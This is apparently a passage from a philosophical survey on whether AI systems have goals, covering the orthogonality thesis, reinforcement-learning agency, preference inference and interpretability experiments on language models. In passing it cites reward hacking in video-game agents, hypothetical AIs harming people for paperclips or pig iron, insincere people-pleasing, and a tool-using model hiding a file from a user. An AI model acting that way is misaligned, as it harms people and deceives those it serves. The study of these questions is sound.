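If Gregory is right, reasoning can change any desire, including a desire for something for its own sake. This contradicts Sinhababu's claim that reasoning changes a desire only when another desire is among the premises. Gregory also thinks the view best explains how desires respond to evidence, but McCormack (2023) disputes this in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*. If Gregory's view is correct, an AI whose goals were beliefs about its reasons might correct those goals as it learned. But Gregory thinks many animals pursue goals with only desire-like states, which respond to reasoning much less than human desires do. An AI might pursue paperclips through similar states, and Gregory's view would give no reason to expect better reasoning to change them.

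### Knowing what is right and caring about it

Even if goals are not beliefs, the learning that makes a system intelligent might also give it moral goals. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung, 2024) discusses an argument of this kind by Peter Railton. Railton cites findings such as the cognitive deficits of psychopaths to suggest that the capacities to respond to evidence and to what matters ethically may have a common basis. If so, removing the moral capacity from a highly intelligent system might damage the rest of its thinking.

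Müller and Cannon argue that a person brought up to count grains of sand could come to see it as a poor way to spend a life, and they ask what would stop an intellect far superior to ours from questioning its own goals in the same way. They accept the orthogonality thesis for purely instrumental intelligence. But they object that people who warn about superintelligence usually have in mind something like human intelligence, only more of it, which would include the ability to question one's goals.

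Dung answers that the thesis is about final goals, while these objections are about moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers without caring what it ought to do. It might also be able to reconsider its goal but have no motive to change it, for the reason Bostrom gives. Human beings do revise their final goals, and Dung suggests two explanations. Perhaps their real final goals are basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they don't revise. Or perhaps AI systems are different because their training fixes their goals independently of their reasoning. The suggestion about drives is weak, because hunger strikers give up food for a cause, and it would be strange to say that the cause was a means to eating.

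The rest of Dung's answer depends on the premise that only what serves an AI's existing goals can motivate it. Anyone who thinks that moral beliefs motivate by themselves will reject that premise. But the answer does show that they have to argue that an AI would be motivated by moral truths, as well as know them. Railton may be arguing for both, if being "responsive" to what matters ethically includes caring about it. On that reading, a superintelligence without moral goals would be unlikely but still possible. The orthogonality thesis would still be true as a claim about which agents are possible, but it would give less reason for worry.

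Olle Häggström has constructed an argument from metaethics that a superintelligence would be motivated to do what is right. It assumes that there are moral truths, that a superintelligence would know them, and that nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without being motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards the existence of moral truths, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards the link between judgement and motive. But Dung points out that the link is a condition on what counts as a moral judgement. If an AI says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone to make paperclips, those who believe in the link will say that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong. Lacking that judgement does not make the AI less intelligent or its actions less harmful.

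Dung thinks critics of the thesis would do better to show that a system must have certain goals in order to learn certain abilities. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to earn more of a reward that its designers specify, provides some evidence against such a requirement. Video-game systems have become expert at circling endlessly to collect points without playing the game as intended. But a superintelligence would have to solve a wide range of complex real-world problems, and Dung leaves open whether designers could teach it to do so with any reward they liked.

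### Could AlphaZero come to want something other than chess?

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* raises the possibility that a system could spontaneously start to behave like an agent even though nobody built it as one. Jebari and Lundborg (2020), in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, argue that a specialised system could not turn itself into a general agent, one able to act in many kinds of situation. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became better than any human. They say it would never come to want anything outside chess, however good it got.

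They call a desire "productive" to the extent that it can direct behaviour in a wide range of situations. A rabbit's desire to satisfy its hunger is productive because, combined with the belief that there is salad nearby, it yields a desire to eat the salad. AlphaZero's desire is to get the pieces on a digital chessboard into a winning position. This can yield a desire to move a pawn from d2 to d3, but not a desire to make paperclips. Even a desire to win chess *matches* would be more productive, since a program that had it and knew enough about the world would try to persuade people to play.

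Jebari and Lundborg use direction of fit to explain why AlphaZero couldn't acquire a broader desire. Someone who believes that it is raining can confirm or refute the belief by looking out of the window, but looking can't confirm a wish for rain. They infer that only an agent's own desires can reinforce its desires, so any new desire has to come from old ones. They also hold that an unproductive desire can't produce a more productive one.

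The world can't confirm a desire, but it doesn't follow that the world can't produce one. Direction of fit concerns what counts as a mismatch and where the fault lies, not how a person or machine came to have the belief or desire. A child who tastes mango for the first time may want more the next day. The taste caused the desire without proving it correct. Perhaps the child already had a general desire for pleasant tastes, but that would be an empirical finding about children, not a consequence of direction of fit. Sinhababu's principle about reasoning would fill part of this gap in the argument, but it applies only to desires that an agent reaches by reasoning. Hormones and brain injuries change what people want without giving them premises to reason from, and a learning algorithm might change a machine's goals in the same way.

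Jebari and Lundborg concede that an outside influence, such as programmers or natural selection, can give an agent desires that it could not have derived. They claim that a specialised AI could not become a general agent through an internal process. How much this rules out depends on what counts as internal. AlphaZero's developers wrote the procedure that adjusted it as it played. If that procedure is an outside influence, the claim may be true, but it doesn't rule out that a system still in training could become a general agent. If the procedure is internal, then an internal process can change the system independently of its desires, and Jebari and Lundborg have not shown that such a process could never produce a new desire.

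The claim that narrow desires can't yield broader ones is also doubtful. A burglar who wants only to open one particular safe may come to want money, tools and a friend in the police, and these desires will guide him in far more situations than his original desire will. Jebari and Lundborg would probably say that his original desire was productive all along, as they say of the desire for paperclips. If so, a desire's productivity depends on what the agent could come to believe and do. AlphaZero has beliefs only about chess and can only make legal moves, so its desire might be broader than it looks.

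Jebari and Lundborg discuss a machine called Iron Ore AI, which wants to produce pig iron and seems specialised only because it knows so little. As it learns more, it discovers ore under people's homes and starts planning to remove them. Jebari and Lundborg think that nobody is likely to build such a machine by mistake. Yet their own method makes the mistake easy, because they attribute a desire to a machine when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. If a program can only make chess moves, we would predict the same moves whether we said that it wants these pieces in a winning position or that it wants to win chess matches. AlphaZero's play therefore can't show which of the two it wants, or whether it wants anything.

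## Whether present AI systems have goals

Besides watching what an AI system does, we can ask how its developers trained it. Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that some kinds of training give a system goals and others don't. He compares AlexNet, a network that labels pictures, with DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games about as well as people do.

AlexNet was trained by *supervised learning*. It received a picture and assigned a probability to each of 1,000 categories. The training procedure then compared this output with the correct label and adjusted the network to make that label more likely. If AlexNet classifies a panda as a teapot, the error is in its output, so its outputs have the mind-to-world direction. Its outputs also had no effect on which picture it received next.

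DQN learned by reinforcement learning. It saw the screen, chose a joystick move and received the change in the score, but nobody told it which move was right. Its moves changed what it saw next, so a move that earned nothing could be worth making for what it led to. DQN estimates Q(*s*, *a*), the total future reward to expect from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each move, the training procedure calculates an error:

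R + γQ(*s′*, *a′*) − Q(*s*, *a*)

R is the reward just received, Q(*s′*, *a′*) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose DQN's estimate for climbing a ladder is 2. Climbing earns no points, but the estimate for the best action at the top is 10. If γ is 0.9, the error is 0 + 9 − 2 = 7, and the procedure raises the estimate for climbing. Later it will also raise the estimate for walking to the ladder.

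For Butlin, an agent is a system that has learned to produce outputs because of what they lead to over a whole episode of interaction. The philosopher Fred Dretske had set a weaker condition. In his theory, a bird's pecking at red pellets is an action if an inner state came to cause the pecking because that state correlates with red pellets. The image classifier AlexNet meets this condition, as Butlin points out, since its inner "panda" pattern came to cause the "panda" label in the same way, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

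Butlin accepts that a second network trained by supervised learning to copy DQN's moves would not be an agent, even if it played exactly as DQN does, because its training took no account of what the moves led to. Whether a system has a goal then depends partly on its past, as it does on Millikan's definition of a directive representation. But someone worried about what the copy will do has little reason to care about this difference.

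It is also hard to say which of DQN's states is the desire, because its Q-values both describe and direct, much like the hen's call in Millikan's example. DQN makes whichever move has the highest Q-value, but each Q-value is also an estimate of reward, and if the reward doesn't come, the estimate is wrong and training lowers it. R-Max, another of Butlin's examples, seems closer to having separate beliefs and desires. It keeps one table of what each action leads to and another of how much reward each situation brings, and it searches ahead for the most rewarding sequence of actions. Yet the reward table is also a record that R-Max corrects when it turns out to be wrong. Only the rule "choose the sequence with the most reward" is not a description that could be wrong. Butlin (2023) holds in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that systems that search ahead in this way may reasonably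 be said to act for reasons.

On Butlin's account, a language model that has learned only to predict the next word of existing text has no goals. When people use it to write, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, but it never learned to choose words for that effect. Butlin mentions that developers fine-tune some models by reinforcement learning, but does not say whether those models have goals. That may depend on whether one output is a whole reply or a single word. If it is a whole reply, the model has learned only which reply earns the highest rating, like a gambler learning which slot machine pays best, and Butlin says that systems built for that problem are not generally agents. If it is a single word, earlier words affect later inputs and the rating covers the whole sequence, which seems to be enough for agency.

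There is less doubt that an agent that writes software has goals, because it runs a test, reads the result and then edits the code. If its developers reward it for producing a working program, they also reward the early steps for helping to make that program possible. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes similar training for models that reason in writing before they answer, with reinforcement learning based on evaluations of the reasoning.

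### A handshake and a refusal

Imagine a robot that shakes hands. It has an expectation of how hard the two hands will press together, and a motor that tightens its grip when the pressure is lower than expected. One setting, the update weight, controls how far the expectation moves towards what the robot feels:

new expectation = old expectation + weight × (felt grip − old expectation)

As an illustration, suppose the robot expects 10 newtons and feels 4.

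| Update weight | New expectation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 + 0.1 × (4 − 10) = 9.4 | The robot squeezes hard, and the other hand gives way |
| 0.9 | 10 + 0.9 × (4 − 10) = 4.6 | The expectation gives way, and the handshake is limp |

On Smith's test, a desire has to survive a contrary perception and also dispose its owner to act. The weight controls only whether the robot's expectation survives, and the robot needs the motor to act on it. Turning down the weight alone therefore doesn't change a belief into a desire. If we disconnect the motor and leave the weight at 0.1, the robot just has a stubborn belief about handshakes, like Fred's belief that it won't rain.

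A chat model's refusals raise the same problem. If a model won't explain how to pick a lock, we could say that it wants its assistant character to avoid the subject, or that it very strongly expects this character never to discuss it. Both descriptions predict the refusal, and they may seem equivalent.

This is partly right while the model is writing. Its probabilities for the next word determine what it writes, whereas an expectation about the weather doesn't affect the weather. If the model gives a refusal a probability of 0.95, it will refuse about 95 times in 100.

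The descriptions differ in what would count as a mistake. In a model trained only to predict text, a 0.95 probability of refusal is too high if the characters in such texts refuse half the time. After developers have raised the probability by rewarding refusals, the frequency of refusals in other people's writing no longer shows that it is wrong. If we still call the probability an expectation, it is unclear what is being expected, other than the model's own behaviour.

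The descriptions also lead to different predictions in other situations. Suppose someone edits the conversation so that the assistant appears to have explained lock-picking already. This is evidence that the character does discuss the subject, so an expectation that it won't should weaken, but a desire that it not do so could persist, and the model might retract the explanation. If the model can also use tools, a desire to keep the information from the user might lead it to remove a lock-picking manual from a folder it is about to send. An expectation about what the character *says* gives it no reason to change the folder. A model that neither retracted the explanation nor removed the manual might have only a habit of producing certain words.

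### Why behaviour fits more than one goal

Tests like these rely on assumptions about how well the system turns its goals into actions. If the shopper comes home with margarine and nobody has seen his list, we can't tell whether he wanted margarine or wanted butter and made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the problem is general. Let π be a system's *policy*, which specifies what it would do in every situation. Let R be its reward function, which specifies how much it values each outcome, and let *p* be its planner, the procedure that turns values into actions. Then

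*p*(R) = π

We can observe a system's policy π, but many pairs of planner *p* and reward function R produce the same π. Suppose a chess program always plays the strongest move. It may plan perfectly and want to win. It may instead want to lose but always pick the worst move for losing, which is the strongest move. Or its planner may ignore R and follow a fixed rule for each position, in which case the program could want anything or nothing. Watching more games won't show which pair is correct, because they all produce the same moves in every game.

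Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle which goal a program has. If a program keeps winning, an observer could say that it wants to win and always picks the best move for winning, or that it wants to lose and always picks the worst move for losing. The second explanation seems perverse, but it is barely longer than the first. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a reasonable preference for simplicity can't separate the true pairing of a goal and a way of choosing moves from other pairings that would be disastrous to act on. They conclude that an observer also needs some "normative" assumptions that observation alone can't supply.

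People make such assumptions about each other all the time. A parent who sees a child reach for a biscuit assumes that the child is reasonably good at getting what it wants. Knowing how an AI system was trained can help justify a similar assumption about it. We know that DQN's training rewarded points, so we dismiss the idea that it wants to lose and is very bad at losing. AI systems may still have goals, since the proof shows only that behaviour alone can't settle what those goals are.

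### Two verdicts on language agents

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), examine whether language models have beliefs and desires at all. They conclude that the models represent the world, but that it is "genuinely open" whether they have the stable dispositions to act that desires require.

Some of their evidence comes from games. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A version of ChatGPT that had already played the responder tended to make higher offers when it became the proposer. Stronger evidence comes from coding agents, which break a task into parts, write and test code, and try something else when a plan fails. This discussion cites work from 2025, so it is newer than the 2024 preprint of *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*

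Goldstein and Levinstein give three reasons for caution about saying that coding agents have desires. A user's prompt sets the goal, each session starts without memory of earlier ones, and training may have produced a patchwork of tendencies instead of a unified set of desires. The point about prompts is weak, because the shopper may get his list from his wife and still want to buy what is on it. The lack of memory doesn't seem decisive either, because a man with severe amnesia can want a drink. The patchwork is a more serious problem, as is the related worry that a small change in a prompt's wording can greatly change what a model does.

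They suggest two replies to the worry about wording. Perhaps each conversation produces a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Or perhaps the same goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the different outputs, and the model sometimes says things it doesn't believe. The second reply shows how much Armstrong and Mindermann's result matters, because with a suitable hidden goal and enough insincerity, almost any inconsistent behaviour would fit a stable desire.

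Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue more favourably in *AI Wellbeing* (2025) that most theories of belief and desire allow that language agents have both. A language agent here is a program built around a language model that stores observations, goals and plans as text and consults them when choosing what to do. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) draw conditions for desire from Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's work. To count as a desire, a state must have a content that the world can match or fail to match, have effects, and behave roughly as common sense says desires do. In particular, it must dispose the agent to act in ways that would bring about what it represents if the agent's beliefs were true.

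Such an agent closely resembles Anscombe's example. The sentence "The kitchen is clean" might appear among its observations or its goals. If a camera then shows a dirty kitchen, the program should correct the observation but keep the goal and start cleaning. The same words have different uses, as they do in the shopper's list and the detective's record. This is a good reason to think that the whole program has states with both directions of fit. But its designers separated the two kinds of state by keeping two lists, and a chat model without such lists may have no similar separation.

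### Looking for goals inside a model

Goldstein and Levinstein expect internal evidence to be more helpful, since researchers can inspect everything that happens inside a language model. A common method is *probing*, in which researchers train a small, separate program (a probe) to predict some fact from the model's internal activity. In one experiment, researchers probed a model that had learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves. The probe predicted whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and was wrong only 1.7% of the time.

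Chalmers points out that finding a proposition inside a system doesn't show what attitude the system has to it. A model that represents a war might believe that the war has happened, have it as a goal, or be supposing it for the sake of argument. Probing also doesn't extend easily from beliefs to goals. Researchers trained the Othello probe using correct answers taken from the board, but there is no comparable source of correct answers about a model's goals.

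The forum post *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* proposes a way around this problem. Researchers first infer a model's preferences from its choices among 10,000 tasks, then train a probe to predict those preferences from the model's internal activity. If the model prefers mathematics problems, the probe may only have learned to detect mathematics. To check, the researchers change the context so that the preferences change. A probe that detects what the model values should predict the new preferences, while one that detects mathematics should fail. This is a good way to rule out that the probe detects only a description of the task. It would not rule out that the probe detects an accurate *belief* about what the model prefers, because that belief would change along with the preferences. To show that the internal state the probe detects has the world-to-mind direction,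 researchers would have to alter that state and see whether the model's choices change.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, 2026) looked for beliefs and plans together. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, to move one step at a time through a grid to a goal square. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from no obstacles to a full maze. The model received the whole grid as text.

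In one set of grids, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door, and it succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of the moves that were not the best available, 75% went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned from its training text that keys are associated with progress in games. That could have given it a slight desire for keys or a mistaken belief that this key would help, and we can't tell which from the moves alone.

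Their probes recovered a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activity, classifying about 70% of squares correctly and usually placing the goal within two squares of its true position. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. These moves may be like the wrong turns of someone who is trying to get home with a bad map. But some would match the decoded map by luck, since two of the four directions are often equally good. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded map.

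The map is belief-like, including its mark for the goal square. It is wrong if the goal is somewhere else, and an onlooker with no wish to get there could have the same map. The model's plan is a better candidate for a world-to-mind state. Arghal and colleagues trained another probe to read off the next ten moves at once. After the model had reasoned about the task, the probe got the next move right 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right in 7% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

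A plan that a probe can read might still be only a prediction of what the model will do. The researchers tested whether the internal states they had found cause the moves by replacing parts of the model's activity with activity from a run in which the agent or the goal was elsewhere. Changing a single layer at the positions where the probes had worked had no effect. Changing every layer at once altered the moves, but only when the change was made at the text of the grid or just before the answer. Replacing everything the model computes about the grid is much like showing it another grid, so this result doesn't identify a state that works as a goal.

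### Rabbits, rhymes and backup plans

Other experiments have found states that clearly affect what a model produces. If a prompt lists pairs such as "rich, poor" and "young, old", a language model will answer "up" with "down". Eric Todd and colleagues extracted a pattern of activity, which they call a *function vector*, that seems to represent this task. When they inserted it while a model was processing the single word "common", the model answered "rare". According to *Chatting with Bots* (2024), function vectors appear to have the world-to-mind direction of fit.

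The philosopher Iwan Williams discusses function vectors and an example from the AI company Anthropic in an episode of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, *Iwan Williams*. Anthropic's researchers gave their model Claude a line of verse about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. Claude continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A representation of "rabbit" was active before Claude began the second line, and it influenced the last word and the words leading up to it.

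Williams compares these states with human intentions in five respects: whether they direct behaviour, how far ahead they reach, how abstract they can be, whether they involve commitment, and whether they take part in planning. The result is mixed. The "rabbit" state does shape a small plan, but representations of other endings, such as "habit", are active at the same time and also affect the line. By contrast, a person who intends to spend a holiday in Denmark doesn't also intend to spend it in Thailand. But commitment is what separates intentions from desires, and people often have conflicting desires, so the competition between endings doesn't count against calling these states desire-like.

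Williams also doubts that the states direct behaviour in every sense. While a model reads a prompt, a function vector may only describe the task in the prompt, and it may begin to direct behaviour when the model starts writing. If the model learned only by predicting text written by others, directing its own writing may be a side effect of training rather than the state's purpose. This applies Butlin's point about history to a single state instead of a whole system.

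Friedman and Duede object that all such methods are too fragile unless researchers also study how a system behaves in many different settings. A probe that seems to find belief might have found *acceptance*, which is treating something as true for practical purposes. A lawyer may accept in court that her client is innocent without believing it. To tell which attitude she has, we would need to see whether it changes with the evidence or with what is at stake. Friedman and Duede also question Williams's doubt that Claude had committed to "rabbit". People often settle on one plan while keeping a backup in mind and leaving room for it, so Claude may have settled on "rabbit" even though "habit" was also active.

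Their remedy is to vary the prompts, tools, conversation history and training, observe what the system does, and use the results to decide what to look for inside it. They compare this to research on weakly electric fish. Scientists had studied how the fish responded to electrical signals applied to the whole body. When they later watched the fish catch prey, they realised that prey produce much narrower signals, and they then found a mechanism for processing these that they had missed.

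Observing more behaviour can't by itself overcome the limit that Armstrong and Mindermann proved, but it can help when researchers combine it with internal evidence. In the case of the useless key, they could tell the model that the key opens nothing and use a probe to check that it represents the key as useless. If the model still went out of its way to fetch the key, a mistaken belief would no longer be a good explanation. Researchers could then look for an internal state that makes the model pursue keys by whatever route is open, and check whether suppressing that state makes it stop pursuing them.
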